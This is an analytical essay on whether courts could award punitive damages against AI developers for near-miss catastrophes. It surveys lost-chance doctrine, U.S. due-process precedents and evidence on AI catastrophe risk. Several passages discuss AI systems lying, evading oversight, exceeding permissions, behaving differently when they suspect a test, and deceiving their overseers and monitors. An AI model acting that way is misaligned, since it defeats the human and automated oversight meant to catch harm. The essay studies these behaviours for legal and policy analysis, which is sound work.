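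The French law that Gonthier declined to follow has recognized *perte de chance*, the loss of a chance, since the 19th century. France's highest civil court extended it to medicine in the 1960s. A French claimant must show that a favorable possibility has definitely disappeared, and receives a fraction of full damages equal to the chance lost. This applies even to chances above 50%, so a patient who lost an 80% chance of avoiding an injury can receive 80% of full damages, as King wanted, whereas an English court would award full damages. The French system has operated for decades without the collapse of ordinary injury claims that Hale feared. French judges, however, require more certainty about causation to begin with, which makes partial awards look less like an exception.

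Courts in England, Australia and Canada compensate people more readily for a lost chance of financial benefit than for a lost chance of a better medical outcome. France does not make that distinction, and Lord Hoffmann noted that an Irish court had recently accepted a medical claim too. Reluctance to compensate people for risk alone is more widespread. Even the French rule applies only once the good outcome has become impossible, so it does not cover a danger that has passed harmlessly.

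French courts come closest to paying for exposure alone in asbestos cases. Since 2010 they have awarded damages to healthy workers for the anxiety of living with the threat of disease, and in 2019 they extended this to workers exposed to other toxic substances. The damages compensate the worker's distress, so they do not depend on multiplying the probability of a cancer by its cost.

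## Can punitive damages reflect harm that never happened?

In 1985 TXO Production, a large oil and gas company, tried to cheat a smaller one, Alliance Resources. TXO had agreed to pay Alliance 22% of the revenue from about 1,000 acres in West Virginia. Its lawyers then found a 1958 deed transferring the right to mine coal there. People involved in that deal told TXO that it had nothing to do with oil or gas. TXO still paid a coal company $6,000 for any rights it might have, tried to get a former holder of the coal rights to sign a false statement, and used the supposed defect in Alliance's title to press for lower royalties. When that failed, TXO sued and lost. The jury awarded Alliance $19,000 in actual damages, for its cost of defending the lawsuit, and 526 times that amount, $10 million, in punitive damages.

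The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award by six votes to three in *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993). The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take property without due process of law, and the Court has long held that a grossly excessive penalty violates this clause. Justice Stevens, writing for himself and two colleagues, thought $10 million was not excessive given what Alliance stood to lose. Its lawyers estimated its share of the future revenue at $5 million to $8.3 million. Stevens suspected they were exaggerating, but he would have upheld the award even if the potential loss were only $1 million, a ratio of 10 to 1.

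He borrowed an example from the West Virginia court. A man fires a gun wildly into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could award $10 in compensation and thousands of dollars in punitive damages. Because the extra money is for punishment and deterrence, no one has to decide whether the people he missed suffered an injury, which is the question that divides courts in claims for risk alone.

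The other three votes for Alliance rested on different grounds. Justice Kennedy pointed out that the jury had never heard the estimate of lost royalties. He voted to uphold the award because TXO had acted with malice, and warned that a case of negligence or strict liability "might present different issues." Justices Scalia and Thomas thought the Constitution did not limit the size of punitive damages at all. Justice O'Connor dissented, calling the estimate something lawyers had invented for the appeal. But she accepted that punitive damages can reflect harm that never happened, and traced the principle to an English case of 1766. A man had been ordered flogged, and the court upheld damages out of proportion to his suffering because the drummers who carried out the order had, out of kindness, flogged him lightly.

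### Potential harm and the ratio test

Three years later, in *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court set out a test for excessive punitive damages. BMW had sold a customer a repainted car as new, and he was awarded $4,000 for the loss in value and $2 million in punitive damages. The Court struck down the punitive award and told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties exist for similar conduct. Potential harm did not help justify the award, because nobody suggested that the repainting threatened the customer with anything worse than the loss in value.

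The Court tightened the test in a case against the insurer State Farm. One of its customers, Curtis Campbell, had caused a crash in Utah that killed one man and disabled another. State Farm turned down offers to settle for his policy limit of $50,000 and assured him that his assets were safe. When a jury trial ended in a judgment of $185,849 against him, the company's lawyer suggested that he put his property up for sale. State Farm eventually paid the whole judgment, but Campbell and his wife sued over how it had treated them. The Utah courts awarded them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages.

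Justice Kennedy wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards with a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages far above single digits would satisfy due process. When compensatory damages are substantial, the limit might be as low as 1 to 1. He allowed for higher ratios when an especially bad act causes only a small economic loss, or when an injury is hard to detect or value. Utah's highest court later set the punitive damages in the case at about $9 million.

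Kennedy also rejected an argument that closely resembles Weil's. The Utah judges had relied on testimony that State Farm hid its conduct so well that it would be punished in at most one case out of 50,000. To an economist, that is a good reason for a large award, because a company punished for one wrong in 50,000 bears the full cost of its conduct only if it pays 50,000 times the harm in that case, or $50 billion on a loss of $1 million. Kennedy answered that the odds of punishment had little to do with the harm the Campbells suffered.

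Weil's formula follows the same economic logic. He would make defendants pay for near misses because nobody could collect damages after the catastrophe. Under *Campbell*, deterrence is a legitimate purpose of punitive damages, but a gap in deterrence does not justify an unlimited award. Weil therefore needs courts to count the catastrophe as potential harm.

### Harm to people outside the case

Jesse Williams smoked Marlboros heavily and died from smoking. An Oregon jury found that Philip Morris had deceived him about the danger and awarded his estate $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages, about 97 times as much. His widow's lawyer had told the jurors to think about how many other smokers like Williams there had been in the state.

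In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held five to four that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring "strangers to the litigation." Justice Breyer reasoned that Philip Morris had no opportunity to defend itself against those people's claims, for example by showing that some of them knew smoking was dangerous, and that jurors would have to guess how many victims there were and how badly they were hurt. He added that the potential harm in the ratio test means potential harm to the plaintiff. In *TXO*, Stevens had also mentioned possible harm to other victims if similar conduct went undeterred.

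Breyer still allowed jurors to treat conduct that endangers many people as more reprehensible than conduct that endangers a few, and a lawyer may argue that the conduct posed a grave risk even if it hurt nobody else. But jurors may not punish the company directly for harm to other people. Stevens, now dissenting, wrote that "this nuance eludes me." He argued that jurors who raise an award because strangers were hurt are punishing the company for hurting strangers. The Oregon court later upheld the $79.5 million award again on state-law grounds, and the justices let that ruling stand.

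Some of Breyer's reasons apply poorly to an AI catastrophe. A developer could hardly argue that millions of bystanders had knowingly accepted the risk. Breyer's reasoning also fits a case where other smokers could bring their own lawsuits, so that an award to Williams's estate might make Philip Morris pay twice for the same harm. The victims of an uninsurable catastrophe could collect little or nothing. But Breyer's concern about guesswork is stronger when the event never happened, and a trial judge would have to follow the holding even if some of its reasons do not fit.

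### How likely must the harm have been?

The leading decision on this point came from a failed property sale. In June 1996 San Paolo, a bank's subsidiary, signed a letter of intent to sell Lionel Simon an office building in Los Angeles for $1.1 million and to negotiate with nobody else. It broke off the talks the next day and sold the building to another group. A jury found that San Paolo had made a fraudulent promise but that the two sides had no binding contract. Simon had lost the $5,000 he paid a lawyer, and a second jury awarded him $1.7 million in punitive damages, 340 times that loss.

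Simon replied that the building was worth $1.5 million, so the fraud had cost him, or could have cost him, another $400,000, which made the ratio of punitive damages to harm only a little over 4 to 1. Justice Werdegar disagreed in the California Supreme Court's *Simon v. San Paolo U.S. Holding Company, Inc* (2005). Simon had never had a right to buy the building, so he would not have owned it even if San Paolo had made no false promises. She cut the punitive damages to $50,000, ten times his actual loss.

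Werdegar accepted that potential harm can count if it was foreseeable, meaning the defendant either intended it or created a "reasonably likely risk" of it. She reasoned that a defendant who can foresee an injury has fair notice that a court may consider it when setting the penalty. California's standard jury instructions follow her approach. Under the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages*, judges should mention potential harm to jurors only if the conduct caused or foreseeably threatened harm to the plaintiff that compensatory damages would not cover.

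She also listed cases in which judges had considered harm that never happened, without endorsing every result. Several of them were near misses.

- In 1987 a railroad tank car leaked flammable gas and caught fire in New Orleans. A Louisiana appeals court upheld $850 million in punitive damages against the railroad, partly because an explosion could have destroyed whole city blocks.
- After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a federal judge noted that far more oil could have escaped if the captain had managed to back the tanker off the reef. The U.S. Supreme Court later limited punitive damages in that case to the amount of the compensatory damages, about $500 million, but under maritime law and not the Constitution.
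- A drunk driver in Georgia caused a woman about $8,800 in damages. The court observed that she could have died.

In the New Orleans case, an American court approved a very large award partly because of a disaster that did not happen. But it did so before *Campbell* and *Williams*. The feared explosion would also have been a worse version of the accident that occurred, whereas in Weil's clinical trial example the catastrophe would be something else that the same system might have done.

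Neither Stevens nor Werdegar multiplied the potential harm by its probability. Stevens counted Alliance's royalties in full, although TXO's claim to the oil and gas was frivolous. If TXO had had a 5% chance of winning, the expected loss would have been $250,000 to $415,000, and the punitive award would have been 24 to 40 times that. Werdegar used likelihood to decide whether a harm counts, and did not discuss reducing the amount afterward. Courts in medical monitoring cases similarly use probability as a threshold rather than a multiplier.

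Weil needs nearly the opposite rule, one that counts an unlikely harm but discounts it. Few people would call a 0.2% chance reasonably likely. He could answer that Werdegar's rule is meant to ensure fair notice, and that a company that knows of a 0.2% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster has been warned. If a court agreed, it would have to discount the harm. Otherwise it would compare punitive damages with the full $1 trillion, and a single-digit ratio would allow up to $9 trillion.

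### The ratio in Weil's example

The 100 plaintiffs in Weil's example have suffered $10 million of harm, and the proposed punitive damages are $2 billion. That is 200 times the harm if a court includes only the plaintiffs' losses, but about equal to it if the court also includes other people's. The second row of the table assumes that the catastrophe would certainly kill all 100 plaintiffs. At $10 million a life, their deaths would be a $1 billion loss, and their expected loss is 0.2% of that, or $2 million.

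| Harm that the court counts | Amount | Ratio of punitive damages to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harm to the plaintiffs | $10 million | 200 to 1 |
| Actual harm plus the plaintiffs' own expected loss in a catastrophe | $12 million | 167 to 1 |
| Actual harm plus everyone's expected loss | $2.01 billion | About 1 to 1 |

*Williams* appears to rule out the last row, because almost all of the expected loss belongs to people outside the case. The second row fits *Williams* better, but it barely changes the ratio, even if we generously assume that every plaintiff would die. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the plaintiffs could receive at most $90 million in punitive damages using the first row and $108 million using the second. Either amount is about 5% of the expected loss Weil wants the company to pay for. Since $10 million is already a substantial award, a court following *Campbell* might limit punitive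 damages to another $10 million.

The gunman example is the best argument for counting the potential harm to everyone at risk. If only the potential harm to the man whose glasses broke counts, firing into a crowd is no worse under the ratio test than firing at one person. Stevens wrote in his *Williams* dissent that compensatory damages measure the harm the defendant did to the plaintiff, while punitive damages are a sanction for the public harm the defendant "has caused or threatened." Weil likewise argues that the awards he proposes serve the basic purpose of punitive damages, which is to correct for compensation that deters too little, and he notes that some precedents support high ratios.

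### Fault, notice and repeated punishment

Even a court that accepted the 1 to 1 comparison would have to find that the company deserved punishment. The California Supreme Court explains that under state law, a plaintiff must show at least a conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety, meaning that the defendant knew of the "probable dangerous consequences" and deliberately failed to avoid them. The developer in Weil's example would not clearly meet this standard, because its own system deceived it. Weil thinks plaintiffs probably could not prove malice or recklessness in most cases of AI harm. The requirement also favors companies that avoid studying their risks, because it is harder to show that they knew about them.

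Weil would drop the malice requirement, but that may not be enough, because a state's punitive awards would still have to satisfy a constitutional test in which fault matters most. Kennedy wrote in *Campbell* that courts should award punitive damages only if the defendant's conduct is so reprehensible that compensation is an inadequate response. He told judges to ask whether the harm was physical, whether the defendant disregarded people's safety, whether the victim was financially vulnerable, whether the conduct was repeated, and whether the harm came from malice or deceit or was an accident. The trial participants' illness was physical, which counts against the developer. But the deceit was the system's, and a careful developer held strictly liable might not have disregarded anyone's safety.

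Several lawsuits over the same system could also punish the developer more than once for the same conduct. Kennedy feared this because a judgment in one case does not bind people outside it. Weil's general formula addresses the problem by giving each plaintiff a share of the total punitive damages equal to their share of all the harm that courts could compensate. If another 100 participants with equal injuries sued in a second state, each of the 200 plaintiffs would receive $10 million instead of $20 million. That works only if both juries know about all the injuries and agree on the size of the risk. Kennedy also wrote that a state generally has no legitimate interest in punishing unlawful acts committed outside its borders, which could be an obstacle if the developer trained and deployed the system elsewhere.

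Legislation would remove some of these difficulties. A statute that published the formula in advance would give developers better notice of the penalty, and a federal statute would avoid the conflict between states. Legislation could also help when courts compare punitive damages with civil penalties, a comparison that hurt the Campbells because Utah's fine for fraud was only $10,000. O'Connor wrote in her *TXO* dissent that punitive damages of $5,000 for a $1 loss might look reasonable if the legislature had set a $50,000 penalty for the same conduct. But a statute could not authorize juries to do what *Williams* forbids, so its drafters would need to persuade judges that charging a company for putting the public at risk is different from punishing it for injuring strangers.

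Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that the effort is worthwhile. He calls Weil's plan an unprecedented use of punitive damages that may violate due process and would require a major change across all of tort law. Given the New Orleans case, "unprecedented" is a little too strong for punishing near misses, but it fits the calculation Weil proposes. Trout also thinks the awards would be such a noisy signal to developers that they might rather spend money on lawyers than on safety.

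Trout would instead require developers to join a government insurance program and pay a fee for each large training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. The limits on punitive damages would not apply because the fee does not punish a past wrong, and the government could collect it without waiting for a near miss. Trout acknowledges that neither a government nor a company could pay for human extinction, but the fee would still give developers a reason to reduce the risk. However, the experts would have to estimate that risk before the system had failed, whereas a jury under Weil's proposal would know at least one way it had failed.

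## Would an estimate of AI catastrophe risk pass these tests?

A jury setting an award and a government setting a fee both need an estimate of the risk. A federal judge in California has already ruled on whether jurors could hear such estimates, in Elon Musk's lawsuit claiming that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had betrayed the company's commitments as a nonprofit. One of Musk's experts was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has studied AI for nearly 50 years. At a hearing in March 2026, according to Local News Matters, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put the risk to humanity's existence at 1% to 3% a year over ten years, which would add up to between 10% and 26%. The lawyer argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their own families.

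Twelve days later, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal trial court for northern California, let Russell testify that AI poses substantial risks and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. She excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic. Musk's side had confirmed that Russell cited extinction probabilities without adopting them as his own, and an expert may not act as "a conduit or transmitter" for other people's statements. She also found that unsupported probabilities would prejudice the jury far more than they would help it.

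In the same order, she accepted a much rougher percentage from Musk's damages expert, who attributed 50% to 75% of OpenAI's value to Musk's contributions. He had explained his method, which started from Musk's share of the early funding, and she wrote that whether she agreed with him was not the issue. An expert can therefore offer a wide estimate without a survival table, but must explain how they reached it and endorse it.

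A plaintiff seeking a catastrophe-scaled award might do better than Musk. The probability of extinction had little bearing on whether OpenAI broke a promise, and ABC News reported that the judge warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers. Weil's formula includes that probability, so it would be much more valuable as evidence. The issue may come up again soon. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control.

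### What experts believe

Surveys are the easiest evidence to find. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports predictions collected in October 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025 and let them revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel in May and June 2026.

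| Survey | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous AI capabilities cause a catastrophe within five years | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2030 | Median 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid |
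| Forecasting Research Institute | The same by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

Individual answers varied widely around the averages. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the extinction question in 2023, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

The surveys also describe different events. Saeri and colleagues count a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilization as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold works out to roughly 800 million deaths. Its panel also considered a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and put the chance of one by 2031 at no more than one in four. Any disaster that met Saeri's threshold for deaths or money would also count as one of these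 smaller events. Yet Saeri's experts gave almost the same probability to catastrophes from just one of 24 risks, and put 17 others at 10% or more. Even allowing for the intangible harms, the two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile, and a defense lawyer would ask the plaintiff's expert to explain the difference.

Marshall trusted survival rates because researchers had counted how many patients survived, but Saeri and colleagues say that their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies."

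Forecasters have a record on shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions made in 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Specialists and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, were about equally accurate. In a separate project with 22 participants, the institute found that specialists worried about AI put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while a skeptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The first figure is more than 160 times the second, and about equal accuracy on short-term questions gives a judge no reason to prefer either.

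The 5% median covers all future AI, but a lawsuit would concern one company's system, so the survey would have the wrong reference class even if every respondent agreed. If 100 equally dangerous systems shared that 5%, each would account for 0.05%, and an award based on a $1 trillion loss would be $500 million. With 10,000 such systems, the award would be $5 million. Nobody knows how many systems to count, and they would not be equally dangerous.

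Weil's formula needs a point estimate, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises people who use forecasts professionally not to treat predictions about human-level AI as "point estimates to optimize around." It recommends using them to structure scenarios instead.

Kauk put the 2023 extinction question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. A lawyer could cite this as consensus, but Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have written, including published polls. If the models learned from much the same text, their agreement adds little evidence beyond what that text contains.

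### Developers' own risk reports

A developer's assessment of its own system fits a lawsuit better. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers particular models. Its argument about misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) relies on claims about those models, including that they are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely."

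The report's overall rating is also a word. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In its assessment of a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after those incidents, so the company may have become less sure of its estimate without measuring a higher risk.

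A jury can't calculate damages from a probability described only as "low." For a $1 trillion loss, the award would be $100 million if an expert testified that "low" meant 0.01%, and $10 billion if another said 1%. The report would still help a plaintiff with the problem that defeated Russell's fourth opinion, since American rules of evidence generally let one side use the other side's statements against it. But a developer that expects its report to be used as evidence has a good reason to leave the numbers out.

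Outside reviewers can make such a report more credible. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's earlier case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible," although it found several of the supporting claims weak. It was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks provide a limited record of outcomes, but such a short record is weak evidence about a rare disaster.

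A court would also ask how independent the reviewers were. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied solely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for a later review of a different section, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The later review deserves more weight because METR saw more, but its finding of "low" risk is not a numerical estimate.

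### Counting misbehavior in tests

Safety tests can measure how often an AI system misbehaves. Testers place the system in a simulated office or computer network, give it a task, and record whether it lies, evades oversight or goes beyond its permissions. If it misbehaves in 30 of 1,000 runs, the rate is 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. An opposing expert can repeat the test. This evidence compares well with cancer statistics on the *Daubert* factors.

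The 3% describes behavior in the test, however. Models often suspect that they are in one, and Anthropic's report acknowledges that this may be more common than the company believes. Suppose a system suspects a test in 80% of the runs and misbehaves in 1% of those, but misbehaves in 11% of the others:

(80% × 1%) + (20% × 11%) = 3%

In real use, with nothing to arouse suspicion, the rate would be 11%. Tests could also overstate the rate, because testers often design situations to tempt a system into misbehaving, and these may be rare in ordinary work. A defendant could then repeat Peppercorn's argument about Matsuyama's cancer, that statistics accurate for one group don't apply to this case.

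The larger problem is that no test records how often misbehavior ends in catastrophe. Researchers in a cancer study count deaths, the loss for which the family wants compensation, but in an AI test they count lies and unauthorized logins rather than losses like the $1 trillion in Weil's example. A thousand more runs would make the 3% more precise but wouldn't show how often misbehavior leads to such a loss.

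### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

An expert could try to close the gap by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps. Weil suggests using some evaluations to estimate the probability that a system is capable of following each pathway, and others to estimate the probability that a capable system would do so. Adding up the expected harm from the examined pathways would give a lower bound on the total, because there may be others.

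These invented figures for the clinical-trial system produce Weil's 0.2%:

- a 10% chance that the system would pursue a harmful goal on a much larger scale;
- a 20% chance that it would then get the access it needed;
- a 20% chance that the remaining safeguards would fail;
- a 50% chance that the harm would reach catastrophic size.

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.002

Tests could support the 10% and perhaps the 20% for the safeguards, but the 50% is a guess. An expert who was wrong by at most a factor of two on each step could be wrong about the overall probability by a factor of 16 in either direction. The probability would be 0.0125% and the award $125 million if every true value were half the estimate, or 3.2% and $32 billion if every true value were double.

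The steps also affect each other. A system that can hide a harmful goal from its developer is probably good at getting past safeguards, so a safeguard failure rate measured on ordinary systems would be too low for it. The sum of the pathway estimates is a reliable lower bound only if those estimates are not too high, because one exaggerated scenario could push the sum above the true risk.

The method has some professional backing, since Anthropic's report assesses specific pathways separately. That would help an expert under *Kumho Tire*, but a judge might admit the test results for the early steps and exclude the final product.

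### What the uncertainty does to the award

With a loss of $1 trillion and 100 equally injured plaintiffs, the choice of probability has these effects:

| Probability of catastrophe | Total punitive damages | Each plaintiff's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | $20 million | $200,000 |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $20 million |
| 2% | $20 billion | $200 million |

The evidence in Elaine DeBurkarte's breast cancer case was unusually vague for a lost-chance claim, putting her chance of survival between 50% and 80%. With full damages of $1 million, that range gives awards from $500,000 to $800,000, so the highest is 1.6 times the lowest. In the table, the highest award is 1,000 times the lowest. The Supreme Court's ratio limits might allow only the $20 million figure.

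The loss is also uncertain. If the catastrophe could cost from $100 billion to $10 trillion, the total could range from $2 million to $200 billion.

Averaging the probabilities doesn't help much. If the jurors found the three in the table equally plausible, the average would be about 0.73% and the award would be $7.3 billion. Without the expert who testified to 2%, the award would be about $1 billion. Expected harm is calculated from the average, not the median, so one witness with a high estimate can determine most of the result.

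Such witnesses exist on both sides. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe ranging from under 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. These estimates are for AI as a whole, and the people listed don't all mean the same thing by a catastrophe, but they show that each party could easily find a distinguished expert who supports its case.

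A range this wide can still be enough to answer a yes-or-no question. If a developer skipped a $100,000 safeguard that would have eliminated the risk, the safeguard was worth buying even at a probability of 0.002%, where the expected harm is $20 million. The jury could find the developer careless without choosing a row of the table, but it would have to choose one to calculate the award.

### Weil's replies and Trout's alternative

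Weil argues that a regulator deciding how strict to be needs the same estimate, and must make it earlier and with less information than a jury. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers regulation because juries would be guessing. But it doesn't show that the jury's estimate would satisfy Rule 702, because courts have held that an agency trying to prevent harm may act on weaker proof than a plaintiff needs. A regulator unsure whether the risk is 0.02% or 2% might also require the same safeguard either way, while a jury's award would change by a factor of 100.

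Weil adds that by the time of the trial a particular system will have failed, and how it failed will be evidence of the danger of deploying it. In his example, the jury would know that the system could deceive both its overseers and the AI system monitoring it. That is evidence about some of the early steps toward a catastrophe. But under the strict version of his formula, experts are not allowed to raise the probability because of the failure, so the jury could make only limited use of this evidence.

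He also points out that jurors rely on the parties' experts in many technical cases. He expects jurors to choose from the range of estimates a reasonable person could have reached, not to find one correct value. The *Matsuyama* jury did something similar when it chose a number between 25% and 50%. Jurors in an AI case would need some reason to choose 0.2% over 0.02%, and if the experts' reasons depend on steps nobody has observed, jurors may choose based on which witness they liked better.

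Weil's scheme requires courts to identify ordinary harms that are correlated with uninsurable risks, and Trout expects such harms to be hard to find. He predicts that courts' estimates of the correlation would be "ad hoc, high variance" and would leave out much of the available information. Two juries considering the same system could choose probabilities that differ by a factor of 100.

For his government insurance program, Trout would instead survey experts regularly, perhaps every year. The government might ask how likely a particular disaster is within a given period if a developer trains a model with a given amount of computing power. To encourage honest answers, he would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an answer and also predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn a bonus if their answer proves more common than the group predicted. For example, if the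 experts predict that 20% of their colleagues will put a risk above 1%, and 35% do, the experts in that 35% earn more. An expert who expects most of the others to answer honestly will earn the most, on average, by doing the same.

Developers would take part because they know things outsiders don't. They would also have a reason to understate the risk, since a higher estimate would mean a higher fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when the government calculates that developer's fee, and filling most of the panel with independent experts.

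The survey would be more consistent than leaving the estimate to separate juries, and developers would know the price before they trained a model. The estimate would still rest on expert opinion rather than a recorded frequency. Each expert's bonus depends on what other experts say, not on what happens, so the survey can draw out honest opinions but can't correct an error that most of the experts share. Trout himself calls for more research on how well the method works.

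A court could also rely on an official risk estimate used to set developers' fees. It would be better evidence than a number one expert prepared for a lawsuit, although a judge would still have to ask whether it applied to the defendant's system.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) develops a version with private money at stake. Trout, who by then worked for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, proposes that lawmakers design an insurance requirement to encourage a specialized insurer, ideally owned by its policyholders, to cover a few major developers for catastrophic risks. Such an insurer would have to turn words like "low" into prices. Professionals would use those prices in their own work, but the prices would reflect losses only up to the policy limit, and Weil's formula concerns the losses above it.

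### Which failures could more data fix?

The results of the six tests from the earlier cases depend on the kind of evidence, so the table lists the evidence that does best on each test.

| Test | Best evidence in late 2026 | Could more data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone recorded the outcomes? | Counts of misbehavior in tests | Not for the step from misbehavior to catastrophe, where the test fails outright |
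| Is the reference class a good fit? | Tests of the defendant's own system | Yes, if tests become harder to tell from real use or companies report real incidents |
| Do professionals use such figures? | Developers' risk reports | Yes, if developers or insurers begin to use numbers |
| Has an expert applied the figures to this case? | Evaluations of specific pathways | Yes |
| Is the range narrow enough to decide the issue? | None, if the award depends on the exact probability | Only partly, because the last step would stay uncertain |
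| Does the probability depend on what this defendant did wrong? | The same test with and without a safeguard | Yes, for misbehavior |

The last test could reduce an award considerably. In Weil's example, the developer pays for the whole 0.2% risk of deploying the system, which makes sense if it is strictly liable for deployment. If its only fault was using a weak monitor, the jury would also need to know the risk with a good monitor. Suppose that risk was 0.15%. The negligence would then have added 0.05 percentage points, and the award would fall from $2 billion to $500 million. Testers can measure how much a better monitor reduces deception in a simulated trial, but not how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe, which might fall by more or by less.

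A growing record of smaller AI disasters might eventually help estimate the risk of the largest ones. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Insurers estimate the risk of extreme floods partly from records of ordinary ones, which works because much the same process causes both. This approach would work poorly for an AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous harm, since it would add nothing to the record beforehand.

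## What else separates a lost chance from an averted catastrophe?

Better records might one day settle the probability. But even if both sides in Weil's clinical-trial case agreed that deploying the system had carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the plaintiffs would still have to explain why a court that awards damages for a patient's lost chance should also award them for a disaster that never happened.

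### Two ways to escape liability

One could argue that ordinary damages sometimes give doctors and AI developers too little reason to take care. A doctor whose patients probably would have died anyway can treat them carelessly without being liable for any of their deaths. An AI developer can ignore any harm beyond what it could pay for. Economists call a defendant that can't pay in full judgment-proof. Trout suggests asking whether a leading developer could survive a judgment of about $20 billion, an amount he thinks insurers could mostly or fully cover. That is twice the ceiling Weil gave on the AXRP podcast.

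The effect on safety spending can be large. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, describes a developer with $5 billion in assets that is trying to prevent a $200 billion catastrophe (in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The risk is 2% without further precautions, and the developer can choose among three safety regimes. The last two columns show the cost of each regime plus the expected loss, first for a strictly liable developer that can lose only $5 billion, then for society.

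| Regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Total for the developer | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The basic regime is best for the developer, but the comprehensive one is best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law gives a better incentive than strict liability, because a careful developer might escape liability altogether. On his figures, this incentive could persuade the developer to spend $50 million on the advanced regime. It would not justify spending $200 million, because even a 2% chance of losing $5 billion costs the developer only $100 million on average.

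The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would not close this gap. It would make developers strictly liable for disasters that, for example, kill at least 100 people or destroy $1 billion of property, but only after the disaster happens. The bill's summary mentions no charge for near misses.

But the two immunities have different causes. The doctor escapes liability because of a rule of proof, which judges made and can relax. The dead patient's family is already in court, and the doctor or his insurer can pay them. The developer escapes because the money would run out, which changing the rules of proof can't fix. Weil therefore has to make the developer pay in a different lawsuit, brought by people who suffered a different harm.

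### The missing cap

A lost-chance award is a fraction of the plaintiff's own loss, so it can never exceed full damages for that loss, however many other patients the doctor endangered. In Weil's example, by contrast, a participant with a $100,000 injury receives another $20 million. If the catastrophe would have cost $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the additional award would be $200 million for the same injury.

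Another difference is that lost-chance awards go to the family of the person who bore the risk, while the danger from the clinical-trial system fell on everyone a catastrophe could have reached. If all eight billion people shared that danger equally, $2 billion comes to 25 cents each, so each participant would collect 25 cents for the danger to herself and almost $20 million for the danger to others.

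According to its abstract, Weil's main paper discusses legislation that would send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. Even if the participants kept only 5%, each would get $1 million, ten times the value of the injury, so they would still have good reason to sue. Trout would also fund safety research, using the fees from his government insurance program. He proposes matching developers' contributions through quadratic financing, a formula that favors projects with many backers. In its standard form, a project that receives $4 million from one developer gets no public money, while one that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets $12 million in public money.

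A fund would address the complaint that a few plaintiffs receive a windfall. It would also make the award look less like compensation for a lost chance and more like a tax on dangerous deployments.

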